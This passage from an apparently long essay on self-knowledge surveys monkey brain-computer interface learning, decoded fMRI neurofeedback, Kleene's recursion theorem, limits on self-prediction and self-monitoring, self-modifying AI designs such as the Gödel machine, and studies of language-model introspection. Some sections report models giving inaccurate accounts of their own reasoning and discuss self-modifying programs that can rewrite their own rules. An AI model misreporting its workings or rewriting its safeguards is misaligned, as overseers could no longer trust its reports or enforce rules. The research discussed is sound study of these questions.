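Fetz's results are compatible with this. In the example with two neurons, a monkey could easily earn food for raising A, because it wouldn't matter if B also went up. With ten numbers to adjust, it could often control two neurons separately if the others were free to vary, but it could not set all 90 independently. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that these shared patterns may be closer to the basic units of voluntary control than single neurons are.

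### What changes in hours and what takes days

Even when the monkeys could use existing patterns, they did not learn as well as they might have. Matthew Golub and colleagues analysed 48 experiments of this kind with three monkeys and compared three ways in which neural activity might have changed:

- **Realignment:** the monkey produces whatever patterns, including new ones, work best with the new mapping while keeping to the ten dimensions.
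- **Rescaling:** if a change in activity now has less effect on the cursor, the monkey makes that change larger, and if it has more effect, smaller.
- **Reassociation:** the monkey keeps the same collection of patterns but uses them for different movements.

Reassociation fitted the results best. The patterns after learning were almost the same as before, but a monkey might now use an old pattern for "up" to move the cursor left. The monkeys got faster but did not regain their original speed. Realignment would have made them considerably faster than they became. Durham (2018), in *The Brain is Less Flexible Than Previously Thought*, quotes Golub as saying nobody on the team had predicted this.

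Shifting the activity for each movement 15% of the way towards the best possible patterns would have produced the same improvement. The patterns for individual movements changed much more than that, but nearly all of the change came from reassigning old patterns to different movements. A lack of incentive does not seem to explain why the monkeys used so few new patterns, since they still had plenty to gain and did not use more when there was more pressure to change.

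One explanation is that the monkeys learned to aim somewhere else. If intending to move up now sends the cursor left, a monkey can move it left by intending to move up. Some researchers have modelled the learning this way. If they are right, the monkey chooses among intentions it already had, and its neural activity changes as a result, much as people using a rotated cursor aimed at a neighbouring target. Unlike the people Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry studied, monkeys cannot say where they are aiming.

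With more time, monkeys can produce new patterns. In 2019, Emily Oby led experiments at the same laboratories that gave two monkeys between 6 and 16 days to learn each of 15 mappings that required patterns outside their existing ones. The researchers introduced each mapping in small steps. The monkeys eventually learned about as much as they normally did in one day with mappings that used existing patterns, and they moved the cursor by producing new patterns. Without the small steps, several days of practice gave inconsistent results.

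New patterns may require changes in the connections between neurons, which would explain why they take days to learn. If so, these monkeys came closer to rewiring themselves than Fetz's did, but they did it by practising, like the cyclist. They also needed a training plan from people who could see all the recorded activity and knew which patterns the final mapping would require. The monkeys saw only a cursor, and they often did not learn the new patterns from that alone.

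### Running a sequence backwards

A monkey may be able to produce a pattern of brain activity but not at the right time. Suppose its activity normally passes through patterns P, Q, R and S, in that order, as it moves the cursor from one target to another. The monkey can produce all four patterns, but it may not be able to produce them in reverse order.

A simple model shows why a brain might not be able to reverse a sequence of its own activity. Let the activity of a group of neurons at the next moment be xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) + iₜ, where xₜ is the activity now, f describes how the connections between the neurons change it, and iₜ is the input from the rest of the brain. Suppose the connections turn activity pattern P into Q and Q into R. To go from Q back to P, the input must cancel the push towards R and supply one towards P. If the rest of the brain can send only certain inputs, the one needed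 may not be among them.

Oby, Degenhart and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment published in 2025. According to Pecchia's *The one-way paths of neural population activity*, they first observed the natural sequences of activity in the monkeys' motor cortex, then challenged the monkeys to change these sequences, including by going through one in reverse. The monkeys had visual feedback showing them how to do it and a reward if they succeeded, but they could not change the order. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) adds that the monkeys also failed when they had to move the cursor sideways from its usual path.

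It is unclear how long this limit lasts. The University of Pittsburgh says the monkeys failed "even after extended practice", but Byron Yu, one of the senior researchers, told Pecchia that the sequences are obligatory "on a one-to-two-hour timescale". Monkeys had also failed to produce new patterns in that time, but succeeded after about a week. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, concludes only that the sequences cannot change rapidly. Yu thinks a change in them would presumably mean that the animal had learned a new skill or that its brain was performing a new computation. If so, days of training might change the sequences too.

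### A green disc with a hidden meaning

Monkeys can't say what they think they are doing. People can, so after decoded neurofeedback researchers can ask them what they know about the pattern they have learned to produce. Researchers have since adapted neurofeedback for language models. Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation*, used decoded neurofeedback to ask whether activity in early visual cortex is enough to improve a person's vision. They worked with ten people:

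1. Each person looked at faint striped patches in visual noise and judged which of three angles the stripes were at: 10, 70 or 130 degrees.
2. The researchers recorded the person's visual cortex with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen, while they looked at patches at each angle. They then trained a program called a decoder to recognise the angle from the activity.
3. They picked one of the three angles at random as the person's target and didn't say which.
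4. The person lay in the scanner without any stripes to look at and tried to "somehow regulate activity in the posterior part of the brain" so as to make a green disc as large as possible. The disc appeared a few seconds later, and its size depended on how closely their activity resembled the pattern for the target angle. Larger discs earned more money.
5. After 5 or 10 days of this, they took the test with the striped patches again.

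In the first 30 attempts, the disc was about as large as expected by chance. By the end of the first day, people were producing the target pattern more than they would have by chance. In the second test, they were better at recognising stripes at the target angle, but not at the other two angles. Six other people who took only the two tests did not improve significantly.

When the researchers asked what the disc had measured, nobody came close to the right answer. They then explained that it had to do with one of the three angles and asked people to pick which one. People did no better than chance. They had learned to control a pattern in their own brains, and this had apparently changed how well they saw, but they did not know what the pattern was.

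The way the decoder works makes this less surprising. For each angle it adds up the activity at many points in visual cortex, multiplying each by a weight, and gets a score s. The disc shows the probability of the target angle:

p(target) = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃))

where s₁ is the score for the target and the other two scores are for the other angles. If all three scores are 0, the probability is one third. If s₁ rises to 1, it is about 58%. Now suppose that s₁ depends on just two points, with weights of +1 and −1. Activity of 3 and 1 gives a score of 2, but so does activity of 5 and 3. The person sees the same disc both times and cannot tell which points were active, let alone that the pattern has anything to do with stripes.

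It is harder to explain how people learned to do it so quickly, because visual cortex can produce a huge number of patterns and the disc gives only one number per attempt. Shibata, Sasaki and colleagues' *Response to Comment on "Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation"* discusses how the method can lead to learning at all. The monkey experiments suggest one possible answer. If activity in visual cortex also varies mostly in a small number of shared patterns, people don't have to search through all the others.

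### How far to trust the result

The researchers chose the target angle at random, so general practice or greater confidence should have improved performance at all three angles, not just the target. The decoder's weights were also spread almost evenly around zero, so people could not have enlarged the disc just by making their whole visual cortex more active.

However, ten people is a small group. The tests combined three angles with four levels of noise, and people clearly improved in only one of the 12 combinations, the target angle when the signal was 6% as strong as the noise. This result survived a correction for testing several combinations. The average improvement was about 1.8 times the standard deviation of the individual improvements, which is a very large effect. Large effects in small groups often shrink when someone repeats the experiment, particularly if the researchers focus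 on the combination with the clearest effect.

People who produced the target pattern more strongly also improved more. Improvement had a correlation of 0.87 with the pattern's strength summed over all attempts. But people who trained for 10 days had more attempts to add up, and the extra practice alone may have made them improve more. The correlation with average strength, which does not automatically grow with practice, was 0.74. With ten people, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

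Other experiments have since reported that decoded neurofeedback can improve perception or change emotional responses, but many of them come from the same group of researchers. *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments* (Cortese, Tanaka and colleagues, 2021), which contains data from such experiments, has ten authors, including all four from the 2011 paper. A larger experiment by people with no connection to the method would be better evidence, especially if some participants unknowingly saw discs based on somebody else's brain. The overlap in authors is no reason to think that the existing results are wrong.

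The test of awareness was also quite weak. The statistics that Shibata and colleagues report imply that the ten answers split four, three and three between the angles, so three or four people picked the right one. Anyone who knew the answer would have picked it, so most of them evidently did not know. But if two people had known and the other eight had guessed, four or fewer would still have been right about 47% of the time. The experiment therefore can't rule out that one or two people had some idea.

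Shanks and St. John's objection applies here too, because people may have known something useful that the questions did not ask about. A woman might have noticed that the disc grew when she imagined a ladder leaning against a wall. She would not have known what the disc measured, and she might not have connected the ladder with any of the three angles, but she would have known what she was doing to make the disc grow. Her control would have been of the same sort as the patients' control over the two images. The researchers could have tested this by asking people after each attempt what they had been thinking about, then checking whether those thoughts predicted the size of the disc.

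Even if these doubts are justified, the disc probably did not teach people how their visual cortex works. A participant certain that her target was 70 degrees would have known only which picture the pattern resembled. She would have had to ask the people running the scanner which parts of her visual cortex were active, or why repeating the pattern helped her see.

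## What a program can establish about itself, from 1938 on

A program does not have to ask anybody for a description of itself. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can obtain its own complete source code, the text a programmer would write, and make use of it. In modern terms, his recursion theorem says that for any computation Q that takes a program's text and an input y, there is a program p for which

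φₚ(y) = Q(p, y)

where φₚ(y) is the result of running p on y. Q might print the text, count its letters or search it for mistakes. Whatever Q does with the text of a program, some program does with its own.

This may sound impossible, because a text that contained a copy of itself would also have to contain a copy of the copy, and so on. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, point out that no finite text can include a literal copy of itself as one of its parts, since the part would be shorter than the whole. But a program can contain a recipe for its text instead. This line of Python, for example, prints itself exactly:

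```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The line stores the text in quotation marks as a template named `c`, in which `%r` marks a gap. The instruction `c % c` fills the gap with the template itself, quotation marks included, and turns the double percent sign into a single one, producing the whole line. Hofstadter named such programs "quines" in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

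The same trick works with other instructions in place of `print`, which is most of what the theorem needs. This line counts its own characters:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(len(c %% c))'; print(len(c % c))
```

It prints 51, which is correct.

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann used the idea to design a machine that builds copies of itself from loose parts. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a copier duplicates a tape of building instructions without interpreting them. A constructor then follows one tape to build a new machine, and a controller attaches the other tape to it. The design uses the instructions twice, once to copy them and once to carry them out, as the Python line uses c.

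Neither line of Python can change its own text, yet each obtains all of it. So step 2 of the argument from missing control, that a mind cannot fully know from the inside what it cannot change at will, does not hold for programs if having the text counts as knowing. But having the text amounts to little knowledge here, because the second line could count the characters of any other text just as well and contains nothing that could work out what a text means. Neither line contains a description of the Python interpreter that runs it, although a longer program could.

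Kleene's theorem also shows only that such programs exist. The program in a pocket calculator, for example, has no instructions for producing its own text. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about language models. The theorem removes one reason for thinking that complete self-description is impossible, but whether a particular mind has any access to its own description depends on how it is built.

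### A complete text without a forecast

A program with its own text may still be unable to work out what it is going to do. Suppose somebody claims to have a predictor, P, that takes the text of any program that prints 0 or 1 and always says correctly which it will print. Anyone could then write a program D that does the following:

1. D builds its own text by Kleene's method.
2. D runs P on that text and gets an answer, 0 or 1.
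3. D prints the other number.

D prints 1 − P(D), so P is wrong about D. Correcting P does not help, because applying the same three steps to the corrected version produces a new program that it also gets wrong. Unlike the device with the red and blue bulbs, which had to detect which button the computer pressed, D works out the prediction for itself, as Scriven's chooser did, so keeping the prediction secret makes no difference.

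The same problem limits learning. In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist John Storrs Hall (2007) discusses a method by Ray Solomonoff that can find any regularity in a string of symbols and predict how it continues. No computer can carry out the method exactly. If one could, someone could use it to write a string of 0s and 1s in which every symbol was the opposite of the one the method had just predicted. The string would follow a definite rule, yet the method would get every symbol wrong. Hall is somewhat encouraged, because computers can approximate the method better and better, and the proof does not set a point at which they must stop improving.

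The argument against P assumes that P covers every program, including D, that P always gives an answer, and that D has time to run P. Dropping any one of these assumptions can make a correct predictor possible. P could give no answer for programs like D and be right about all the rest. Or suppose that every program has to finish within 1,000 steps. A predictor can then be right every time by running each program for 1,000 steps and seeing what it prints. This takes more than 1,000 steps in all, so none of the programs has time to run the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts.

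The time limit gives an outsider an advantage over the program. Someone with a faster computer can find out what the program will print before it prints it, but the program itself usually can't compute its output any faster than by running to the end. There are simple exceptions, such as a program with a line that prints 51, which could easily include the fact that it will print 51.

### Too little room for a complete record

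A program's text is usually much smaller than the full state of the machine running it, which includes everything in memory. A machine with N bits of memory has 2ᴺ possible states, so an uncompressed record of its current state takes N bits. The record would fill the memory and leave no room for a program to read it.

If the machine sets aside only k bits for the record, it can hold 2ᵏ different records, so each record must stand for an average of 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ states. With 10 bits of memory and a 6-bit record, there are 1,024 states and 64 records, or an average of 16 states per record. Compression can help if the machine never enters most of its possible states. If this machine used only 64 of them, 6 bits would be enough to identify the current one. The self-printing line is compressible in a similar way, because half of its text follows from the other half.

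The argument therefore does not stop a machine from keeping a summary of its state, or several partial ones, as Minsky proposed for minds.

Thomas Breuer's *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) derived a related limit from a consistency requirement instead of by counting states. Counting proves little if a device can show infinitely many readings, because an infinite collection can match up one to one with a larger collection that contains it, as the even numbers do with the whole numbers. Under Breuer's requirement, when a gauge is part of the system it measures, its reading partly describes the gauge itself, so the reading can be accurate only if it indicates a state in which the gauge shows that reading.

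Suppose a box contains a lamp, which is on or off, and a pointer, which points left or right. The box has four states. If "left" means that the lamp is on and "right" means that it is off, the pointer is wrong when it points left with the lamp off or right with the lamp on. A different code would not help, because the pointer points left in two of the four states, and that reading cannot show which of the two the box is in. In general, a device inside a system cannot distinguish two states of the system that differ only outside the device, because the device is in the same condition in both. Breuer's proof covers classical and quantum systems, whether or not they are deterministic.

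The proof assumes that the device is only part of the system, that the reading describes the system's present state, and that the device has to distinguish every possible state. The last assumption is very demanding. If a wire moves the pointer left whenever the lamp comes on and right whenever it goes off, the two states in which the pointer does not match the lamp never occur, so the pointer is always correct. The proof also does not rule out accurate records of the past, and a second gauge outside the box could distinguish all four states.

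In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (*Entropy*, 2024), Chris Fields, James Glazebrook and Michael Levin concluded more broadly that systems cannot, in general, test their own models of themselves. They considered systems in which one part monitors or controls the rest. In their model, two interacting systems exchange a limited amount of information across the boundary between them, and each has access only to what appears at that boundary. The monitoring part therefore receives signals from the rest of the system but does not observe the rest's internal workings or itself. A second monitor could watch the first, but nothing would watch the second. The researchers concluded that adding monitors can never produce a complete representation of the whole.

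Their model applies only if the monitor and the rest of the system are separate enough to have a boundary between them. The restriction also applies to any two systems, including a neuroscientist and the brain she is studying. It therefore gives no reason why self-knowledge should be worse than other knowledge, except that the neuroscientist can choose where to put her electrodes and the monitor cannot choose its connections. The restriction also holds only "in general", so some predictions of a model can still be checked. A cyclist cannot check a complete model of her brain, but if the model predicts that she can ride without holding the handlebars, she can quickly test that prediction.

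### Designs for minds that edit themselves

Despite these limits, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a self-improving "seed AI" in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001). It would start with modest abilities, use them to improve its own code, and use the improved code to make further improvements. He thought it would have an advantage over people because it could read and rewrite its source code, while people evolved without access to their neurons. He also wanted to give it a sense for code that would serve it as sight serves people.

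The extra sense matters to the proposal because a system can have access to its code without knowing what to change in it. Hall reviews AM and Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's attempts to build programs that learned by discovering new concepts and rules. Eurisko could revise its own rules of thumb. Hall says the two programs came closest to the kind of learning that AI researchers wanted, but both stalled after a promising start.

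Hall did not think this settled the matter. He found the example of science the most convincing argument for unlimited improvement. Individual scientists forget things, get set in their ways and die, but there seems to be no upper limit to what the scientific community can learn. If a machine could match one scientist, a collection of such machines could match the community. This is a reasonable argument, but it makes access to one's own code look less important, because the community has kept learning even though no scientist can read or edit their own neurons.

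Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, describes self-modifying systems on two separate scales, how much of themselves they can change and how much of their own workings they can observe. He argues that making more of a system changeable can raise but never lower the limit on what it could achieve, because the system could always set the newly changeable parts back to how they were. This holds for the limit, but Schaul notes that learning might get in the way. A system with more parts to adjust has more ways to adjust them badly. Some things always stay fixed, such as the computer's basic operations and the laws of physics, and Hofstadter made the same point about neurons.

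The most exact design of this kind is the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that may rewrite any part of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for solving problems and a second program that searches for proofs.
2. It also starts with a list of axioms, statements that the proofs may take for granted. They describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known about the environment, and the rewards that the machine should maximise.
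3. The proof searcher tries out programs that propose a rewrite and produce a proof about it.
4. The machine carries out a rewrite at time t only if it finds a proof that u(rewrite at t) > u(carry on at t), where u is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.
5. The rewrite may replace anything in the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

The axioms can include a full description of the software that contains them, for the same reason that a program can print itself. Schmidhuber also proves that each rewrite is the best available, in the sense that the machine would not do better to keep its current code and continue searching for other rewrites. This result holds only if the axioms are consistent and can describe the reward.

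The proof search can be very slow, because it gives each candidate a share of computing time that shrinks with the candidate's length. If there are 10 possible instructions and the right candidate is 20 instructions long, its share is about 1 in 10²⁰. If that candidate needed a thousand steps, it would take about three million years to finish on a computer doing a billion steps a second. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to find an easier proof that justified the change. Schaul says that designs like this were never meant to be practical. More recent systems named after the Gödel machine test their changes instead of proving that they help.

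The machine also cannot read everything in its own memory. Schmidhuber's example is the instruction pointer, a number that records which instruction the computer is carrying out. It changes many times while any program is reading it. The hardware could save a copy at regular intervals, and the machine could sometimes work out past values from its code, but he accepts that it may be unable to deduce other quantities. Minsky's worry about disturbing what one examines therefore applies even to a machine that is free to rewrite all its software.

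### Why a proof cannot vouch for the next prover

A machine that acts only on proofs faces another difficulty when it considers building a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve building agents very similar to themselves, which may approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, to trust a successor, such an agent must be able to prove that the successor's conclusions will be true.

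The difficulty comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for arithmetic, and write □A for "T proves A". One might expect T to prove □A → A for every statement A, since this says only that whatever T proves is true. Löb showed that T proves □A → A only if it already proves A. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose T proves □A → A. Construct a sentence L that says "if T proves L, then A". This uses the same trick as the self-printing program.
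2. If T proves L, it also proves that it has proved L. Together with what L says, that gives a proof of A. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □L → □A.
3. Combining this with the assumption in step 1, T proves □L → A.
4. But □L → A is what L says, so T has now proved L.
5. T can check that proof, so it proves □L, and by step 3 it proves A.

If T proved □A → A for every A, it would prove it when A is "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that 0 = 1, and so it would prove every statement, true or false.

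Now suppose that an agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, and that it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule:

1. The successor will do something only if T proves that it is safe.
2. The agent doesn't know which actions these will be, because the successor will meet situations that the agent has not foreseen.
3. To approve the successor, the agent therefore has to prove in T that any action is safe if T proves that it is safe.
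4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about an action only if it already proves that the action is safe.
5. So the agent would have to establish the safety of every action the successor might take, and there would be little point in building a successor to work it out.

The agent wrote all of its successor's code and has full access to it. The code may even be identical to the agent's own. But the agent cannot get a general guarantee that its own method of reasoning leads to the truth, and more access to the code would not provide one.

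The Gödel machine seems to have the same problem. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small amount of time it takes. But a faster searcher also carries out rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are good. Löb's theorem prevents the machine from proving that rewrites will be good simply because they come with proofs. The machine could still prove that particular changes are worthwhile for other reasons, such as saving memory that its problem-solving program needs.

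There are partial ways around the obstacle. The agent could use a stronger system than its successor, for example T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. It could then approve a successor that used T alone. But that successor would need a weaker system for its own successor, so an agent that started with ten such assumptions could approve ten generations, each able to prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods that avoid this weakening, but said that the methods only partly solved the underlying problem and that the case of agents reasoning with probabilities was still open.

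That case now looks more promising. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but the paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. These results cover idealised agents and fall short of a guarantee about real ones, but they suggest that the obstacle comes from demanding proof, which few minds do.

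### Simulating oneself before making a change

Zhang and colleagues went back to Kleene's theorem and used it to construct a program that examines its own behaviour and then edits itself. They combine three operations: f_T simulates a program for at most T steps, V evaluates what happened, and M uses the evaluation to produce a modified text. By the recursion theorem, there is a program ω whose behaviour is the same as that of the text M(V(f_T(ω))). In each round it does the following:

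1. It rebuilds its own text from a stored description.
2. It simulates that text for up to T steps.
3. It evaluates the record of the simulation.
4. It writes a modified text, with a new description to match, and the computer runs this in the next round.

The simulation needs a limit of T steps because a program might run forever. But the limit also restricts what the simulation can cover. If simulating one step takes at least one step, ω needs at least T steps to simulate T steps of a run. The simulated copy of ω also starts by running a simulation, so it will still be doing that when the T steps end. If a program simply followed the four steps, its simulation of itself would never reach the evaluation or the editing. The simulation could provide useful information if the program did other work first, such as solving problems, because it could then cover that work.

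The paper proves that such a program can eventually turn itself into any other program. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the proof has the program go through every possible text in order, with an evaluator that accepts everything, until it reaches the right one. If the text is 100 characters long and there are 100 possible characters, that is up to 10²⁰⁰ texts. The result still matters for safety, because the program can rewrite any rule in its own code. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that a rule meant to be permanent has to be enforced from outside.

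They also argue that if a system can make any chosen change to any part of itself and leave the rest as it was, it must be able to produce its complete source code, because one possible choice is "change nothing", and carrying that out means writing out the whole text again. On this argument, complete control requires complete knowledge, which is the reverse of step 2. However, the argument assumes that a system changes itself by writing out a new version in full. A program that can overwrite the contents of memory location 500 only needs the number 500, and can leave everything else alone without reading it. This does not show that such a program could choose its changes well.

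Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can decide, for every possible rewrite, whether it is an improvement. They derive this from a theorem Henry Rice proved in 1951, but the contrarian program D shows why it is true. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program performs above some standard. Someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own text, then performs badly if the checker passes it and well if the checker fails it, so the checker would be wrong either way.

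This rules out a checker that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. Replacing a slow sorting method with a faster one that gives the same results is an improvement in most programs, and programmers can prove it. An evaluation that looks only at the first T steps can also reach a verdict every time, but a program that does well for those steps may go wrong on the next.

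### Which limits matter to a finite mind

Schmidhuber argues that Rice's theorem is irrelevant to a machine that will only meet a limited number of events, because the theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs. Strictly speaking, he is right, since a finite machine could be tested on every case it might meet, given enough time and a bigger machine to do the testing. But this would often take too long to be practical. A system with only 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ possible cases, and checking a billion of them a second would take around 40 trillion years.

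Approximate knowledge takes far less work to obtain. If someone tests the system on 1,000 randomly chosen cases and it makes no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of cases. This holds however many possible cases there are, but only if the system is later used on the same sort of cases. The test also cannot rule out a rare but disastrous failure.

The counting argument and Breuer's proof apply to finite minds, including people, but they rule out only a complete record of the mind's present state. Someone who wants to know whether she is too tired to drive needs only one bit of information. The argument against universal predictors affects her in practice only if she tends to defy her own forecasts. Löb's theorem matters only if she insists on proving that her future judgments will be sound. Most people who learn to ride a bicycle expect, without such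 a proof, to be able to ride it tomorrow because they could ride it yesterday. Fields and colleagues conclude that self-models are at best heuristic, which would cause her little difficulty.

Like Minsky's reasons, these arguments apply equally to a machine that can rewrite all its software and a person who can't change a single synapse, so they do not support step 2.

A program can copy its own text and experiment on the copy, which a person cannot do with her brain. Schaul describes an observer who runs a clone of an agent on tasks the observer chooses. A program with the right permissions could do the same to a clone of itself. It could start two copies in the same state, change one thing in one of them, and compare the results, leaving the original unchanged. A student would have needed a similar experiment to find out whether her dislike of a teacher had put her off his accent. The program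 would still learn about itself by watching another system, so anyone else with the two copies could learn the same thing.

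## Whether language models can report their own workings, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can check a language model's account of how it did a task by tracing its internal calculation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. They found two routes working in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. If the first route narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the second gets a last digit of 5 from the 6 and the 9, the only possible answer is 95.

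When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the model had used a different one. It probably learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, while training shaped how it adds only according to whether its answers were right. Someone who had never looked inside the model would have given the same explanation, much as Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders gave the same explanations as the people who had made the judgments.

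The explanation would have been right if the model had written out its working, because the carried 1 would appear in the text and later runs would use it. The two parallel routes produced only the answer the model gave straight away. In a post about the research, Anthropic compares the limits of learning about a model by talking to it with the limits of people's self-knowledge, since even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

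### How much of a network can reach a report

By a rough count, very little of a network could appear in its own description. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 32B, which has about 32 billion weights. Each of its 64 layers outputs 5,120 numbers for every token (a word or word fragment). That makes 327,680 numbers per token, or roughly one for every 100,000 weights.

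The model therefore could not hold a copy of its weights in the layer outputs for one token. Writing out all the weights would take around 30 billion tokens, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits and each weight takes up 16 bits in the format that Rubin and colleagues used.

Like Minsky's point about memory, this rules out a complete description but not a useful summary. The way a network uses its weights is a bigger obstacle. Suppose part of a layer receives two numbers, x and y, and passes on ax + by, where a and b are weights. If x and y are both 1, later layers receive the same 5 whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 4 and 1. One way to distinguish the two cases is to set x to 1 and y to 0 and look at the result. An engineer can do that, or read the weights from the model's file, but an ordinary run of the model includes neither step. Letting the model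 change its weights at will would not add either step.

A model's later layers do receive activations from earlier layers, so most experiments on self-report have asked whether models can report their activations or facts about their behaviour.

### Reports that an outsider could match

Song and colleagues count a self-report as introspection only if an outsider with equal resources could not judge the model as well. They applied this standard to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The program picks token i with a probability proportional to e^(sᵢ/T), where sᵢ is the network's score for that token and T is the temperature. If the only two candidates have scores of 2 and 0, the first has an 88% chance of being picked at a temperature of 1 and a 73% chance at 2.

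*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* gives an example in which Google's Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and correctly judged that its sampling temperature was low. But when Song and colleagues tested models systematically, the models judged the temperature used to generate their own sentences no better than chance, and no better than they did for other models' sentences.

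A model seems to have had no way to pass. Temperature affects only the choice of token after the network has produced its scores, so nothing in the weights or activations records it. The model has to infer the temperature from the words so far, which anyone can read. This is a good reason not to count a correct guess as introspection, but it leaves open whether models can report states that their activations do contain.

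Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) used a version of neurofeedback to test whether models can report their own activations. They showed Llama models sentences, each with a label that depended on the model's activations when it read the sentence, and the models learned to predict the labels of new sentences. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel suspected that the models could predict the labels from the content of the sentences alone. For example, some sentences described telling a baby that you love her and others described telling her that you hate her, and the labels might have followed that difference.

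The researchers trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent words before the model's first layer processes them. The classifiers predicted one set of labels at least as well as the model did. For another set, they broke the connection between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always giving the more common answer.

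Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in a test of whether models can judge how strongly they hold a belief. For example, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France is given a text claiming that it is Rome. Llama 3 70B correctly classified the strength of its original belief into one of three categories 46% of the time. A classifier that saw only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. The model may not have used the same clues as the classifier, but if a classifier can pass the test without seeing the model's activations, a model that passes may not have used them either.

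### Predicting oneself and describing trained preferences

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one language model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. According to Singh and colleagues, Binder's team acknowledged that a model could do this by running through the imagined situation to see what it would do. Similarly, a woman can predict whether she would order porridge by imagining the menu, without knowing anything about how she chooses.

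It is also unclear whether the advantage has to do with the self. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a separate study in which Song and two colleagues found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones. A model is most similar to itself, and the researchers found no further advantage after accounting for this.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report something closer to the reasons for their choices. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options using randomly generated preferences, which set how much each feature of an option mattered. The models could then report these preferences accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved their accuracy.

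The design resembles the experiment that asked people how much each feature of a home had mattered to them. Because the preferences were random, general knowledge of what buyers like would not have helped in reporting them. The result also shows why the ratio of weights to activations can mislead: a report of this kind needs only a few numbers, however many weights the training changed.

Plunkett and colleagues accepted that the models might be drawing on stored knowledge about their preferences rather than observing themselves as they chose. People may also rely on stored knowledge when they say they care about kitchens. In another experiment, researchers made a model take risks without changing its weights, by training a single vector, a list of numbers added to its activations. The model's description of its own attitude to risk changed too, which makes it less likely that such knowledge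 always comes from a separate stored description.

### A concept placed in the activations

Jack Lindsey, who also worked on the addition study, wanted a test in which the text gave nothing away. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* he used what he calls concept injection:

1. He recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for the same request with other words. The difference is a vector that stands for bread.
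2. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and that they would do so on some trials.
3. On those trials he replaced the activations h at one layer with h + αv, where v is the bread vector and α is the strength of the injection.
4. He asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.
5. He counted a success only if the answer made sense, named the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word.

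The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so a model can't tell from the prompt alone whether one occurred. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. None of Anthropic's released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, though their actual false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%.

Lindsey checked whether the injections simply made the model more likely to answer yes, and found that they did not for unrelated questions where the answer was clearly no. Telling the model it could talk about any concept it liked, whether or not it detected an injection, also made little difference. The model's success did depend on having the set-up explained. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of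 the 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept.

In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection had clearly affected the answer, but the model did not report it.

In a second experiment, closer to what a model might need to do in ordinary use, Lindsey forced the model to respond to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually replied that the word was an accident. When he also injected the bread vector while the model read the sentence, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the forced word had no such effect.

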